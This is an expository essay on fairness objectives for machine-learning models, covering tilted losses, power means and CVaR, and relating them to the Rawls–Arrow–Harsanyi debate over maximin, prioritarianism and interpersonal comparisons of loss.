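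Whether the objective is at fault depends on what the designer cares about. Someone who cares only about A and M should want (0.5, 2.75, 2.75), but under that model two people are almost as badly off as the worst-off person under the other model. Because the tilted objective L also counts the middle person's loss, a designer who minimises it rejects the perverse change described earlier, from losses of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15 to 0.39, 0.35 and 0.01, unless λ is above about 28.

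No single r can reproduce these choices. For each model, L equals a weighted average of A and M, but the weights vary from model to model. At λ = 1, the weight on A is 69% for (1, 2, 3) and 47% for (0.5, 2.75, 2.75).

### Training with a tilt

Unlike the maximum, L has no kinks when the underlying loss is smooth, so a computer can minimise it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that lowers L fastest. Higher values of λ make this slower. In the version of the guarantee that Rigobon gives, each step multiplies the remaining error by at most

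1 − Cmin / (Cmax + 2Cλ),

where Cmin and Cmax bound the curvature of each person's loss and C bounds its squared slope. If Cmin is 0.1 and the other two constants are 1, cutting the error to a tenth takes at most about 68 steps at λ = 1, 480 at λ = 10 and 4,600 at λ = 100. Rigobon saved time by starting the search at each new λ from the model found at the previous one.

Training is often faster than these guarantees suggest. Li and colleagues tried values of λ up to 200 and never needed more than about twice as many steps as ordinary training. In one experiment, they compressed credit card data into fewer dimensions. For each of two education groups, they measured the extra loss in accuracy compared with the best compression for that group alone. With λ = 200, the extra losses were almost equal, as in an earlier minimax method. With λ = 10, the gap between the groups narrowed less.

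For some other tasks, they tried a list of λ values and kept the one with the fairest results among those that did not worsen average performance. Under that rule, no gain to the worst-off can justify a loss in average performance, so the implied rate of substitution is zero even if the chosen λ is 100.

Li and colleagues also use negative values of λ, which give less weight to people with larger losses. At λ = −2, someone whose loss is 0.5 above another person's gets 0.37 times that person's weight. Negative values help when the largest losses come from bad data. In a drug-discovery task where 40% of the training targets were random noise, the tilted model's error was 1.10, compared with 2.83 for ordinary training. A positive λ would have given the corrupted records the most weight. A large loss can mean a corrupted record or a person whom the model serves badly, and the designer has to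 find out which before choosing the sign of λ.

When the designer tilts group averages instead of individual losses, each person's weight can depend on the size of their group. Rigobon's group formula counts every group once, so if a group of 10 and a group of 990 have the same average loss, each member of the small group has 99 times the weight of someone in the large one. Li and colleagues multiply each group's term by its size, which makes those weights equal. The two formulas also differ at the utilitarian end, where λ is near 0. There, Rigobon's gives the average of the group averages, which is not the average over people unless the groups are the same size.

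Later work has extended the method:

- *Generalization*. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) shows that if each group's measured loss is a reliable guide to its loss on new cases, then so is the tilted objective, for every λ at once. A designer can therefore compare many values of λ without needing a separate guarantee for each.
- *Clustering*. *Efficient k-means with Individual Fairness via Exponential Tilting* (2024) uses a tilt when sorting data into clusters, so that each cluster's centre moves closer to the points it represents worst.
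- *Quantum learning*. *Quantum Learning with Tunable Loss Functions* (2025) applies the objective to models that learn from quantum data.
- *One case at a time*. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) deals with programs that update after every single case. With n = 1, the logarithm undoes the exponential and L is just that case's loss, whatever λ is. The paper changes the formula so that λ still has an effect.

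### Powers instead of exponentials

Economists more often use powers to move between the average and the minimum. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, did so while defending average utilitarianism, the view that someone behind the veil would maximise their expected utility. If U is a positive measure of how well off a person is, −U^(−a) ranks certain outcomes in the same way for any a above zero, but a higher a makes the person more averse to risk. Choosing behind the veil then amounts to maximising

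W = [U₁^(−a) + … + Uₙ^(−a)]^(−1/a).

Arrow stated that W approaches the smallest utility as a goes to infinity, and wrote that this "can easily be proved", but he did not print the proof. It takes two steps:

1. Let m be the smallest utility. The sum includes m^(−a), and none of its n terms is larger, so it lies between m^(−a) and n × m^(−a).
2. Raising all three to the power −1/a reverses their order, so W lies between n^(−1/a) × m and m. As a grows, n^(−1/a) approaches 1, and W is squeezed towards m.

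Convergence can be slow. With 1,000 people, the lower limit is 0.50m when a is 10 and 0.93m when a is 100. Arrow concluded that Rawls's rule is a limiting case of average utilitarianism, not its opposite, though he thought the rule had unacceptable consequences.

Under Arrow's formula, the rate between two people is (Uⱼ/Uᵢ)^(a+1), which depends on the ratio of their utilities, not the gap between them. Someone with half another person's utility counts 4 times as much if a is 1, and 2,048 times as much if a is 10. Letting the exponent be any number from zero upwards gives a wider family of objectives, which underlies the economist Anthony Atkinson's index of inequality and the "alpha-fairness" that engineers use to share network capacity. An exponent of 0 gives the utilitarian rule, and an exponent of 1 maximises the product of everyone's utilities.

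Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that the best policy can be highly sensitive to the exponent. They compute a small set of policies that contains a near-best one for every exponent in the family. Decision-makers can then compare these policies instead of arguing over the exponent.

For losses, the corresponding formula is the power mean, [(ℓ₁^q + … + ℓₙ^q) / n]^(1/q), with q at least 1. It equals the average at q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) derives this family from axioms and calls it "malfare". The rate of substitution between persons i and j is (ℓᵢ/ℓⱼ)^(q−1).

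The choice between powers and exponentials matters most for small losses. If q is 3, someone with a loss of 0.02 counts four times as much as someone with a loss of 0.01, and the same is true of losses of 0.80 and 0.40. Under the tilted objective with λ = 5, the rates for the same two pairs are 1.05 and 7.4. A designer who thinks tiny errors are harmless has reason to prefer the exponential, while one who can't say what a unit of loss means has reason to prefer the power, because its rates don't depend on the unit.

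### Averaging the worst tail

A designer can also minimise the average loss of the worst-off share α of people, such as the worst tenth. Financial analysts call this conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, and calculate it as

CVaR = min over c of { c + (1/α) × the mean of max(0, ℓᵢ − c) },

where the best c is the loss at which the tail begins. If α is 1, CVaR is the average over everyone, and if the tail contains a single person, it is the maximum. For the worst half of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, it is 5 under Model 1, 4.5 under Model 2 and 5 under Model 3, so the designer chooses Model 2.

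CVaR gives equal weight to everyone inside the tail, however much their losses differ, and no weight to anyone outside it. Under Model 1, the tail is Carla and Dev, with losses of 2 and 8. If Ana's and Ben's losses both doubled from 1 to 2, CVaR would stay at 5. Rigobon's complaint about infinite rates applies to CVaR, even though it lies between the average and the maximum, because the rate between a person inside the tail and a person outside it is infinite.

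Li and colleagues note that CVaR also has an adversary, who can raise anyone's weight to at most 1/α times its normal level without penalty. The tilted objective replaces this hard limit with a gradual penalty. They also discuss a closely related objective, entropic value-at-risk, in which the designer chooses a share α and the calculation finds the corresponding λ. That may be easier than choosing λ directly, since a share of people has an obvious meaning.

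A designer can avoid the infinite rate by minimising A + r × CVaR. Each person in the tail then counts 1 + r/α times as much as someone outside it. This is the earlier formula for a worst-off group, except that people's losses, rather than their race or sex, determine who is in the group.

A further generalisation gives each rank its own weight. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalised Gini welfare function, which economists devised to measure income inequality. The weights are positive and decrease from the worst-off person to the best-off. Equal weights would give the utilitarian rule. If three people's weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the worst-off counts three times as much as the best-off, however large or small the gap between them. When two people's losses are nearly equal, a tiny change can swap their ranks and therefore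 their weights, whereas the tilted objective would still weight them almost equally.

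## Should the worst off have absolute priority?

A designer can produce almost any rate of substitution by adjusting a tilt, an exponent or a tail share, but the formulas provide no moral reason to prefer one rate to another. Rawls thought that theories that balance one good against another generally have this weakness. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he considered drawing indifference curves between two moral goods, much as Rigobon later proposed for prediction. He found nothing irrational in the method, but still gave the worst-off a priority that no gain to better-off people can outweigh.

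### Barry's curves and Rawls's priority rules

Rawls borrowed the curves from the political philosopher Brian Barry, who had used them in *Political Argument* (1965). Rawls put the total satisfaction in a society on the horizontal axis and how equally people share it on the vertical axis. The slope at any point on a curve shows how much weight someone gives to equality there. As equality falls, the person wants a larger increase in the total to make up for each further loss.

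Two people can accept both principles and still draw very different curves. Rawls calls a theory intuitionist if it has several basic principles and no rule for weighing them. Intuitionists may describe their weights exactly enough for other people to predict their judgments, but they can't give an ethical reason for those weights. Rawls allows that intuitionism may be true, since morality may be too complex for anything better. He still calls it "half a conception" of justice, because when two intuitionists draw different curves, neither can offer the other an argument.

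A designer who chooses a rate of 0.5 is an intuitionist in this sense unless they can explain why it shouldn't be 0.4. Converting the rate into a weight per person, as described earlier, makes the choice easier to discuss but doesn't justify it.

Utilitarians avoid the problem by having only one principle, while Rawls has several and puts them in lexical order. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. He compares such an order to a series of constrained maximisations, in which each principle applies within limits set by the ones before it.

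A lexical order works only if a society can fully satisfy the earlier principles. For example, it can secure equal liberties for everyone and then turn to incomes. If maximising total utility came first, there would always be more utility to pursue, and the later principles would never matter. Rawls admits that a lexical order seems immoderate and can't be strictly correct in general, but he defends it as an approximation that may hold under special conditions.

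Rawls would put a principle first only if it can be satisfied while leaving room for others, and he puts his own maximising principle last. By this test, a cap on worst-case loss is a better candidate for first place than minimax fairness. A model can meet a cap and still pursue other aims, whereas minimax fairness uses average loss only to break ties.

Arrow noticed that Rawls and the utilitarians need not disagree about the priority of liberty. If no one would give up any liberty for more income, a utilitarian who adds up everyone's satisfactions will also put liberty first, which leaves the difference principle as the real dispute.

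### Right angles, straight lines and smooth curves

Economists call the difference principle maximin, because it maximises the minimum. The equivalent rule for losses is to minimise the largest loss. Rawls draws the principle's indifference curves as right angles on a chart with one person's prospects on each axis. Their corners lie on the diagonal, where the two people are equally well off. If two people have 10 and 20, raising the second to 1,000 is no improvement under this principle unless the first gains as well.

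A utilitarian's curves on this chart are straight lines, because a unit of benefit counts the same whoever gets it. Rawls also draws smooth curves that bend towards the origin. On these curves, further benefits to a person matter less as that person gains relative to the other. He describes this view as less egalitarian than his own and "perhaps more plausible at first sight".

The three shapes can lead to three different choices. In this table, the sum of square roots is an example of a ranking with smooth curves.

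| Distribution | Person 1 | Person 2 | Lowest | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 12 | **10** | 22 | 6.63 |
| Q | 9 | 16 | 9 | 25 | **7.00** |
| R | 4 | 24 | 4 | **28** | 6.90 |

Someone who follows the difference principle chooses P and would still choose it if Person 2 had a million under Q. Under the smooth ranking, the move from P to Q is worth making because Person 1 loses little and Person 2 gains a lot, but the move from Q to R is not, because Person 1 loses too much.

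### Arrow's objection

Arrow objected that under maximin, any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to people who are better off, as long as the loss doesn't push them below the worst-off. He imagined medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin would apparently require society to provide these procedures.

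Rawls had already raised a similar objection to his own view. It seems extraordinary, he wrote, that the justice of giving the well-off another billion dollars should depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He compared this to a choice between two gambles. One pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. A person who looks only at the worst outcome always takes the second gamble, because 1/n is more than 0. When n is a million, they give up a chance at a million to guarantee at least a millionth.

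Rawls replies that real societies never face such choices, because institutions can't move arbitrary amounts from one class to another. In a just society, higher rewards for some people cover the cost of their training or attract them to work that benefits everyone, and wider access to education keeps the rewards from growing too large. The prospects of the rich and the poor therefore tend to rise together. Rawls adds that the difference principle would still apply if they didn't.

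Arrow thought the factual claim was plainly false. A government can easily help the rich at the expense of the poor, for example by cutting both welfare payments and the top rates of income tax. Even with perfect equality of opportunity, inheritance and luck would create inequalities, and then people's interests would conflict. He also argued that if everyone's prospects did rise together, maximin would lead to the same policies as maximizing the sum of utilities, so Rawls's distinction between them would make no practical difference. Rawls had conceded something close to this in his book, writing that in such conditions his principle and average utility have "somewhat similar practical consequences".

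A curve like the ones Rawls draws shows how far this agreement goes. Suppose a society has four workers for every entrepreneur. If entrepreneurs' prospects are x better than in an equal society, workers' prospects are x − x²/40 better. Raising the entrepreneurs' rewards helps the workers until x reaches 20 and hurts them after that.

| Weight on each worker, relative to an entrepreneur | Entrepreneurs | Workers | Average |
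|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 25 | 9.375 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 21 | 9.975 | 12.18 |
| 20 | 20.25 | 9.998 | 12.05 |
| Infinite (difference principle) | 20 | 10 | 12 |

Everyone gains up to x = 20, and nobody in the table would stop before then, so Arrow is right about that range. Beyond it, the people in the table disagree about where to stop. The workers' curve is flat at its peak, so only someone who gives the workers absolute priority would stop exactly there, as with the credit file described earlier. But someone who gives them a weight of 20 would stop at almost the same point.

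The billion-for-a-penny case requires a different curve, on which the worst-off keep gaining tiny amounts while everyone else loses enormous amounts. Rawls relies on the claim that no just society faces such a curve. Designers can compute their own frontier, so they don't have to rely on a similar claim.

### Harsanyi's cases

The economist John Harsanyi used the idea of choosing without knowing one's own position before Rawls did, and reached a utilitarian conclusion. Arrow thought maximin would be unacceptable if its results differed from those of utilitarianism. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), Harsanyi argued that they do differ in some important cases, and that maximin gives the wrong answer in those cases.

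In one of Harsanyi's cases, two patients are critically ill with pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy. Patient B has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months. Harsanyi thinks that B, the less fortunate patient, would get the drug under the difference principle, but that common sense supports treating A.

Harsanyi's drug example is weaker than it looks, because whichever patient goes without the drug dies. Suppose the drug would give A forty more years or B three more months. If we count only future years, A and B get 40 and 0 when A is treated, and 0 and 0.25 when B is treated. The minimum is zero either way. Harsanyi describes in a footnote a version of the difference principle that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, and under that version A gets the drug. His conclusion that the principle favors B requires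 B to count as worse off for some other reason, such as having had a worse life so far.

Harsanyi's education example doesn't have this problem. A society with a surplus can either teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or give remedial training to someone with a severe intellectual disability. The training would bring only a trivial benefit, perhaps the ability to tie shoelaces. The disabled person is worse off in either case, so the difference principle requires the training, even if paying for it means denying higher education to any number of people who badly want it.

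Rawls had defended such implications by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource they have no prior claim to isn't using them as a means. If it were, he argued, sacrificing one person's important need to another's trivial one would be an even clearer violation.

Rawls answered in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". He did not mean it to guide how a doctor treats patients or how a university treats students. Harsanyi called this defence inept. He pointed out that a country also has to decide whether its medical staff should give priority to the patients they can help most or to the most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a decision must involve before different moral principles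 apply.

That question misses Rawls's point, since the difference principle applies to a society's basic institutions, however many people are involved. The larger cases are harder to dismiss because national health and education systems plausibly belong among those institutions.

Harsanyi's strongest example is saving, which is clearly a macro question. If each generation is richer than the one before, saving takes from poorer people to benefit richer ones. The difference principle would therefore require zero net saving. Harsanyi points out that Rawls avoids this result only by setting the principle aside between generations and assuming that people care about their descendants. Rawls may be right to do so, but then the priority of the worst-off has an exception even at the macro scale he designed it for.

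Harsanyi still considered maximin useful as an approximation. If a study based on maximin recommends a top marginal tax rate of 50%, a utilitarian can conclude that the right rate is no higher, and perhaps not much lower.

### Priority and attitudes to risk

Many economists thought Rawls had reached the difference principle by assuming that people behind the veil are extremely afraid of risk. Arrow's limit result, described earlier, encourages this reading. Harsanyi ridiculed the assumption with the example of a New Yorker who can either keep a tedious, badly paid job or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. A person who follows maximin must stay in New York because the flight might crash, however unlikely that is, and by the same reasoning could never cross a street.

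Rawls replied that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the first did not depend on the second. In his reply to the economists Sidney Alexander and Richard Musgrave, Rawls (1974) treated risk aversion as a consequence of his theory, not an assumption behind it. He later explained that the people behind the veil act as trustees for citizens with fundamental interests, such as freedom of conscience. They may look timid when they refuse to gamble with those citizens' freedom of religion, but their duty as trustees requires it.

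Rawls had never recommended maximin for everyday decisions, and he later agreed with Harsanyi that doing so would be irrational. He thought it made sense when three conditions hold:

- The person choosing has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

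These conditions fit a choice between guaranteed liberties and a system that might take them away. They fit a choice between two income levels less well, at least once everyone has enough. In a later restatement of his theory, Rawls said that these conditions lend little support to the difference principle. He based his case for it on reciprocity, the idea that people who gain more should do so on terms that also benefit those who gain less.

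This concession weakens the argument for absolute priority. People who want to avoid intolerable outcomes have a strong reason to insist on a floor, but that reason weakens above it. Kaufman (2013) defends the argument from maximin in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, but he denies that the minimum people seek behind the veil is a level of income or other such goods, or that the difference principle supplies it. If he is right, we can't use the argument to decide where to set a minimum income, let alone where to cap prediction losses.

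Rawls also argued that people must be able to keep the agreement they make behind the veil, even if they turn out to be among the losers. Alexander replied that this can count against maximin, because a person may find it just as hard to keep an agreement that takes most of what they have in order to give someone worse off a tiny benefit.

### Institutions, not prediction errors

The difference principle ranks social systems by the long-run prospects of their least advantaged class. Rawls measures those prospects in primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, which people want whatever their other aims. Low prediction loss isn't a primary good, although a bank's model can affect people's incomes and opportunities when the bank uses it to refuse them loans.

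The person with the largest loss under a model may not be disadvantaged in Rawls's sense. If that person is a wealthy applicant with an unusual credit history, minimax fairness would raise the losses of poorer applicants to reduce the wealthy applicant's loss. The difference principle does not support that.

Rawls's reply to Harsanyi also makes his theory a poor defence of minimax fairness in a single model. He gives a doctor's decision and a university's as examples that maximin should not govern, and hospitals and admissions offices now use models to make such decisions. A designer who applies maximin to one of these models can't dismiss the antibiotic and education cases as misuses of the principle, and needs a separate argument for giving the worst-served person absolute priority.

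### Priority with a finite weight

Many positions lie between giving the worse-off no priority and giving them absolute priority. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne contrast utilitarianism, which gives the worse-off no priority, with leximin, which favours even a tiny benefit to a worse-off person over very large benefits to better-off people. They ask whether a theory can give the worse-off some priority without making it absolute.

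The best-known view of this kind is prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian adds up f(u) over everyone, where u is a person's well-being and f rises more slowly as u grows. If f is the square root, a small benefit to someone at 4 counts five times as much as the same benefit to someone at 100. Rawls's smooth curves have this form, and so does the tilted objective when a low loss represents high well-being.

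Prioritarianism gives more moderate answers in Harsanyi's cases. If the antibiotic would give A forty years and B three months, A's gain is 160 times B's. A prioritarian who gives B's gain five or ten times the weight of A's would therefore treat A, even if B has had a much worse life. The disabled person gets remedial training if it would help them substantially or if the alternative is a minor luxury for someone else.

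Prioritarianism weights each person by how badly off they are, whereas a constant rate of substitution between average and worst-case loss gives extra weight only to whoever is worst off. If the two worst-off people are almost equally badly off, a prioritarian gives them almost equal weight.

Rawls objected to all such views because someone has to choose the weight, and he argued in his reply to Alexander that this choice presupposes an underlying conception of justice. It is fair to ask for a justification of the weight, but an infinite weight needs one too. Rawls thought reciprocity justified it. Someone who doubts that can accept his point about intuitionism and still think that a weight between 5 and 20, though imprecise, is closer to the truth than an infinite one.

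Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, call the controversy between Rawls and Harsanyi "fairly crude" in retrospect, because both sides contrasted maximin too sharply with adding up utilities. They use a rule called min-of-means, which includes both as special cases. It starts from a set of acceptable ways to weight people, calculates the weighted average of well-being under each, and scores a distribution by the lowest result. The score is the ordinary average if the set contains only equal weights, and the well-being of the worst-off person if it contains every possible weighting.

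Suppose each of two people must receive between 30% and 70% of the weight. The weighted average is lowest when the worse-off person gets 70%, so P, Q and R in the earlier table score 10.6, 11.1 and 10.0, and Q scores highest. Adding 60% of the average to 40% of the minimum gives the same scores, and this is a constant rate of about 0.67. A constant rate is therefore one version of min-of-means, and choosing r means deciding how unequally anyone could reasonably weight people.

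Mongin and Pivato also criticise both sides for ignoring uncertainty about outcomes. A society can look for the person with the worst expected outcome, or it can find the worst-off person in each possible outcome and then average over the outcomes. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the lotteries over models described earlier. Using Model P one time in five and Model Q otherwise gave each group an expected loss of 0.34, which is better than the 0.40 loss of the worse-served group under Q alone. But after the draw, the worse-served group's loss is 0.50 under P and 0.40 under Q. The average is 0.42, which is worse than using Q every time.

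Mongin and Pivato recommend mixing the two methods. With equal weights, the lottery scores 0.38 and still beats Q, but by a much smaller margin than on expected losses alone. A designer who gives the worst-off priority has to decide whether that priority applies before or after the draw.

### The average above a floor

One rival to Rawls's difference principle keeps his equal liberties and fair opportunities but maximises average utility, subject to a guaranteed minimum for everyone. Rawls found such mixed views much harder to argue against than pure utilitarianism, because they rule out its most objectionable results.

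The guaranteed minimum works like a cap on worst-case loss. In the society of entrepreneurs and workers, a floor of 9.9 for workers gives entrepreneurs prospects of 22 and workers 9.9, the same result as a weight of 2.5 on each worker. A floor of 9 changes nothing, because the utilitarian's choice already gives workers 9.375. A floor of 10 selects the same point as the difference principle.

Rawls asks how anyone would set the floor and adjust it when circumstances change. If the society became twice as productive, the most the workers could have would rise from 10 to 20. A floor of 9.9 would then have no effect, and the utilitarian would leave the workers with 18.75. Someone who raised the floor to 20 would again be choosing what the difference principle recommends, perhaps without realising it. Rawls argues that nobody can tell which principle such a person holds until that person explains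 how they choose the floor, though he doesn't claim that they secretly accept his.

He makes the same complaint about maximising average utility minus c times the standard deviation, which measures how spread out people's utilities are. In the example, c = 0 gives the utilitarian result and c = 0.5 gives the difference principle's. But c = 1 gives entrepreneurs 16.7 and workers 9.7, which leaves both groups worse off than under the difference principle. A large enough penalty for inequality therefore leads to levelling down, which never happens with a floor that the society can meet.

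A defender of the floor can answer Rawls by basing the floor on something other than intuition, such as the cost of adequate food and housing. This gives a reason for priority to drop sharply at one level, as the drug-dose threshold mentioned earlier does. The answer is less convincing when harm rises steadily and no level stands out.

Rawls also thought the difference principle would be easier to apply than a principle of average utility, because people can often agree on what would help the least advantaged, while estimates of average utility are so rough that the powerful can skew them in their own favor. This matters less to a model builder, who can calculate average loss at least as reliably as the loss of the worst-served person.

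### Many small gains against one grave loss

With finite weights, however, enough tiny gains to the better off can outweigh a large loss to someone worse off. Suppose one person's well-being falls from 20 to 10 while each of n people at 100 gains 0.01. A utilitarian accepts this once n exceeds 1,000. A prioritarian who sums the square roots of well-being accepts it once n reaches about 2,620. A steeper function raises this threshold but doesn't eliminate it. Many people think that no number of trivial gains could justify such a loss. They would say, for instance, that a whole country should share the cost of an expensive drug that greatly helps a few patients with a rare disease.

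But anyone who refuses to let trivial gains add up may be committed to absolute priority. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, prove that this refusal leads to maximin, given replication invariance and some standard assumptions, including the Pigou–Dalton principle introduced earlier. Replication invariance requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better when we replace each person with the same number of identical copies.

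For example, suppose someone judges that raising one badly-off person from 10 to 11 is worth a loss of 0.01 to each well-off person, however many well-off people there are.

1. Take a society with 100,000 people at 10 and 100,000 people at 100.
2. Raise one person from 10 to 11, at a cost of 0.01 to each of the 100,000 well-off people. By the judgment above, this is an improvement.
3. Do the same for 999 other people at 10. The well-off have now lost 10 each and are at 90, while 1,000 of the badly-off are at 11 and 99,000 are still at 10.
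4. Share the gains equally among the badly-off, so that all 100,000 of them are at 10.01. The Pigou–Dalton principle supports this, since it only transfers well-being from better-off people to worse-off ones.
5. Compare the result with the starting point. Each badly-off person has gained 0.01 and each well-off person has lost 10.
6. By replication invariance, the same judgment must hold for a society of two. A gain of 0.01 to the worse-off person justifies a loss of 10 to the better-off one.

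The same steps work with a smaller gain, or with a million well-off people for every badly-off one. A judgment that seemed only to protect people from grave losses therefore leads to the absolute priority that Arrow attacked. Fleurbaey and Tungodden call the two unwelcome options the tyranny of aggregation, in which many tiny gains outweigh one grave loss, and the tyranny of non-aggregation, in which a tiny gain to the worst off outweighs large losses to any number of others.

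One way out is to give up replication invariance. Suppose the worst-off person has a weight of 1, the next-worst-off 0.9, the next 0.81, and so on. Everyone else together has at most nine times the weight of the worst-off, so no number of gains of 0.01 can outweigh a loss of 10 to that person. With one person at 10 and one at 100, this rule rejects a gain of 0.01 to the first at a cost of 10 to the second. With a hundred people at each level, however, it accepts the same exchange between the two groups, because the better-off hundred come so late in the order that they have almost no weight. Whether a policy is fair would then depend on the size of the population, even if the share of people at each level stayed the same.

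A constant rate between the average and the minimum seems to avoid both tyrannies. If the only person at the bottom falls from 20 to 10 while everyone else gains 0.01, the minimum falls by 10 and the average rises by at most 0.01, so any rate above 0.001 protects that person, however many others gain. Rates below several hundred also rule out a loss of 10 to everyone else for a gain of 0.01 to the worst-off.

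But this protection applies only when a person's loss lowers the minimum, so it depends on how badly off other people already are. If another person is already at 10, the minimum stays the same when the first falls from 20 to 10, and 1,001 gains of 0.01 are enough to justify the fall. Step 2 of the argument also fails under a constant rate, because raising one of 100,000 people from 10 to 11 leaves the minimum unchanged.

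## What must be measurable before a finite rate makes sense?

Putting a finite weight on the worst-off person's loss, whether 5 or 500, and weighing it against other people's losses makes sense only if the designer can compare the sizes of those losses. Minimax fairness for individuals requires only a ranking of who is worse off than whom. An infinite rate may therefore look like the safe choice when nobody can say how much worse off one person is than another.

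### Sizes and ranks

Suppose Model E gives two people losses of 0.1 and 0.5, and Model F gives them 0.3 and 0.4. A colleague then persuades the designer that harm grows with the square of the loss.

| | Losses | A | M | Squared losses | A | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.1, 0.5 | **0.30** | 0.50 | 0.01, 0.25 | 0.130 | 0.25 |
| Model F | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.35 | **0.40** | 0.09, 0.16 | **0.125** | **0.16** |

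Squaring keeps the losses in the same order, so Model F has the lower maximum on both scales. But Model E has the lower average on the original scale, while Model F has the lower average on the squared scale. On the original scale, moving from E to F raises average loss by 0.5 per unit of worst-case loss removed, so a designer who accepts an increase of at most 0.2 stays with E. On the squared scale, F is better on both measures, so E isn't on the frontier. A rate of 0.2 is therefore meaningful only if the designer specifies the loss scale it applies to.

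To use the maximum, a designer has to compare how badly off people are overall but not the sizes of their gains and losses, while the average requires the reverse. Suppose the designer learns that the first person bears an extra harm of 0.3 under either model, so the losses are really 0.4 and 0.5 under E and 0.6 and 0.4 under F. The average still favours E by 0.05, because the extra harm is the same under both models, but the maximum now favours E instead of F.

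A designer who minimises A + rM needs both kinds of comparison. Even when both are available, the numbers can be partly arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings differ, but the warmer of two days and the larger of two rises are the same on both scales. Similarly, multiplying every loss by 100 or adding 5 to every loss doesn't change which model has the lowest A + rM.

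### Groups and lotteries

Minimax fairness between groups lacks the individual rule's advantage because it averages losses within each group, and an average depends on the sizes of the losses. Suppose the two members of Group 1 have losses of 0 and 0.6, and the two members of Group 2 have losses of 0.35 each. The group averages are 0.30 and 0.35, so Group 2 is worse off. If the losses are squared, the averages are 0.18 and about 0.12, so Group 1 is worse off. A designer who wants to help the worst-off group would therefore help a different group on each scale, whereas the person whose original loss is 0.6 is the worst-off individual on both.

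Counting mistakes avoids this problem. If every loss is either 0 or 1, any rescaling that keeps a mistake worse than a correct prediction leaves the groups in the same order. But this requires treating all mistakes as equally harmful, which the earlier loan example showed to be doubtful. It also makes the individual rule useless for comparing models that make mistakes, since they all have a maximum loss of 1.

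With lotteries, the individual rule also depends on the sizes of losses. Someone with an even chance of losing 0 or 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.30, which is better than a certain loss of 0.35. If the losses are squared, the gamble becomes worse. A designer who randomises between models to lower the largest expected loss therefore relies on the sizes of losses, even if no one else's loss enters the calculation.

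### Log-loss or mistakes

Choosing a loss function means choosing a scale. Let q be the probability a model assigned to the actual outcome. Classification error is 1 if q is below one half and 0 otherwise. Squared error is (1 − q)², and log-loss is −log q. A near miss with q = 0.4 and a confident mistake with q = 0.1 each count as one classification error, but their log-losses are 0.92 and 2.30.

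Log-loss and squared error both fall as q rises, so they rank individuals in the same order and lead to the same individual minimax model. But the same finite rate can lead to different models under the two losses. Suppose Group 1 is 80% of applicants and Group 2 is 20%. For Group 1, q is 0.9 when the prediction is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. Predictions for Group 2 are less confident, so q is 0.6 when they are right and 0.4 when they are wrong. Model J misclassifies 10% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2, while Model K misclassifies 20% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2.

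| Loss function | Model J: A and M | Model K: A and M | Rise in A per unit fall in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 0.16 and 0.40 | 0.22 and 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Squared error | 0.12 and 0.24 | 0.18 and 0.22 | 3 |
| Log-loss | 0.395 and 0.673 | 0.562 and 0.632 | 4.1 |

A designer whose rate is 1 deploys K if they count mistakes and J if they use either of the other losses. Switching to K replaces near misses in Group 2 with confident mistakes in Group 1, and only a count of mistakes treats the two as equal. This matters for methods like Diana and colleagues', which train on log-loss as a substitute for mistakes. A designer who would accept a rate of 1 for mistakes, but enters it as the rate for log-loss, gets J instead of K.

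Which scale is closest to harm depends on how people use the model. If a bank refuses everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is below one half, near misses and confident mistakes lead to the same refusals, so a count of mistakes is the better guide. If the bank sets interest rates from the predictions, a confident mistake costs the borrower more than a near miss. When Rigobon discusses rates of substitution, he assumes that someone has already constructed a loss for the application, and he asks only that the same measure apply to everyone.

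### What the theorems prove

Arrow showed that if no comparisons between people make sense, the only rule that meets a few reasonable conditions is a dictatorship, in which the social ranking follows one person's preferences. In the 1970s, economists worked out which rules are possible when only some comparisons make sense. Their theorems are about utilities, but they apply equally to losses.

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, require any rule to meet three conditions. The ranking of two options must depend only on people's losses under those two options. Lowering someone's loss without raising anyone else's must count as an improvement. Swapping losses between people must not change the ranking.

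They prove that if sizes are comparable but levels are not, the rule must be the utilitarian one. For example, the losses (0.1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4) have the same total. Since levels can't be compared between people, the designer can subtract 0.1 from the first person's loss under both options and 0.4 from the second person's. That leaves (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0), which differ only in who bears the loss, so the two options are equally good. Repeating these steps, and reordering people where necessary, gives the same result for any two options with equal totals.

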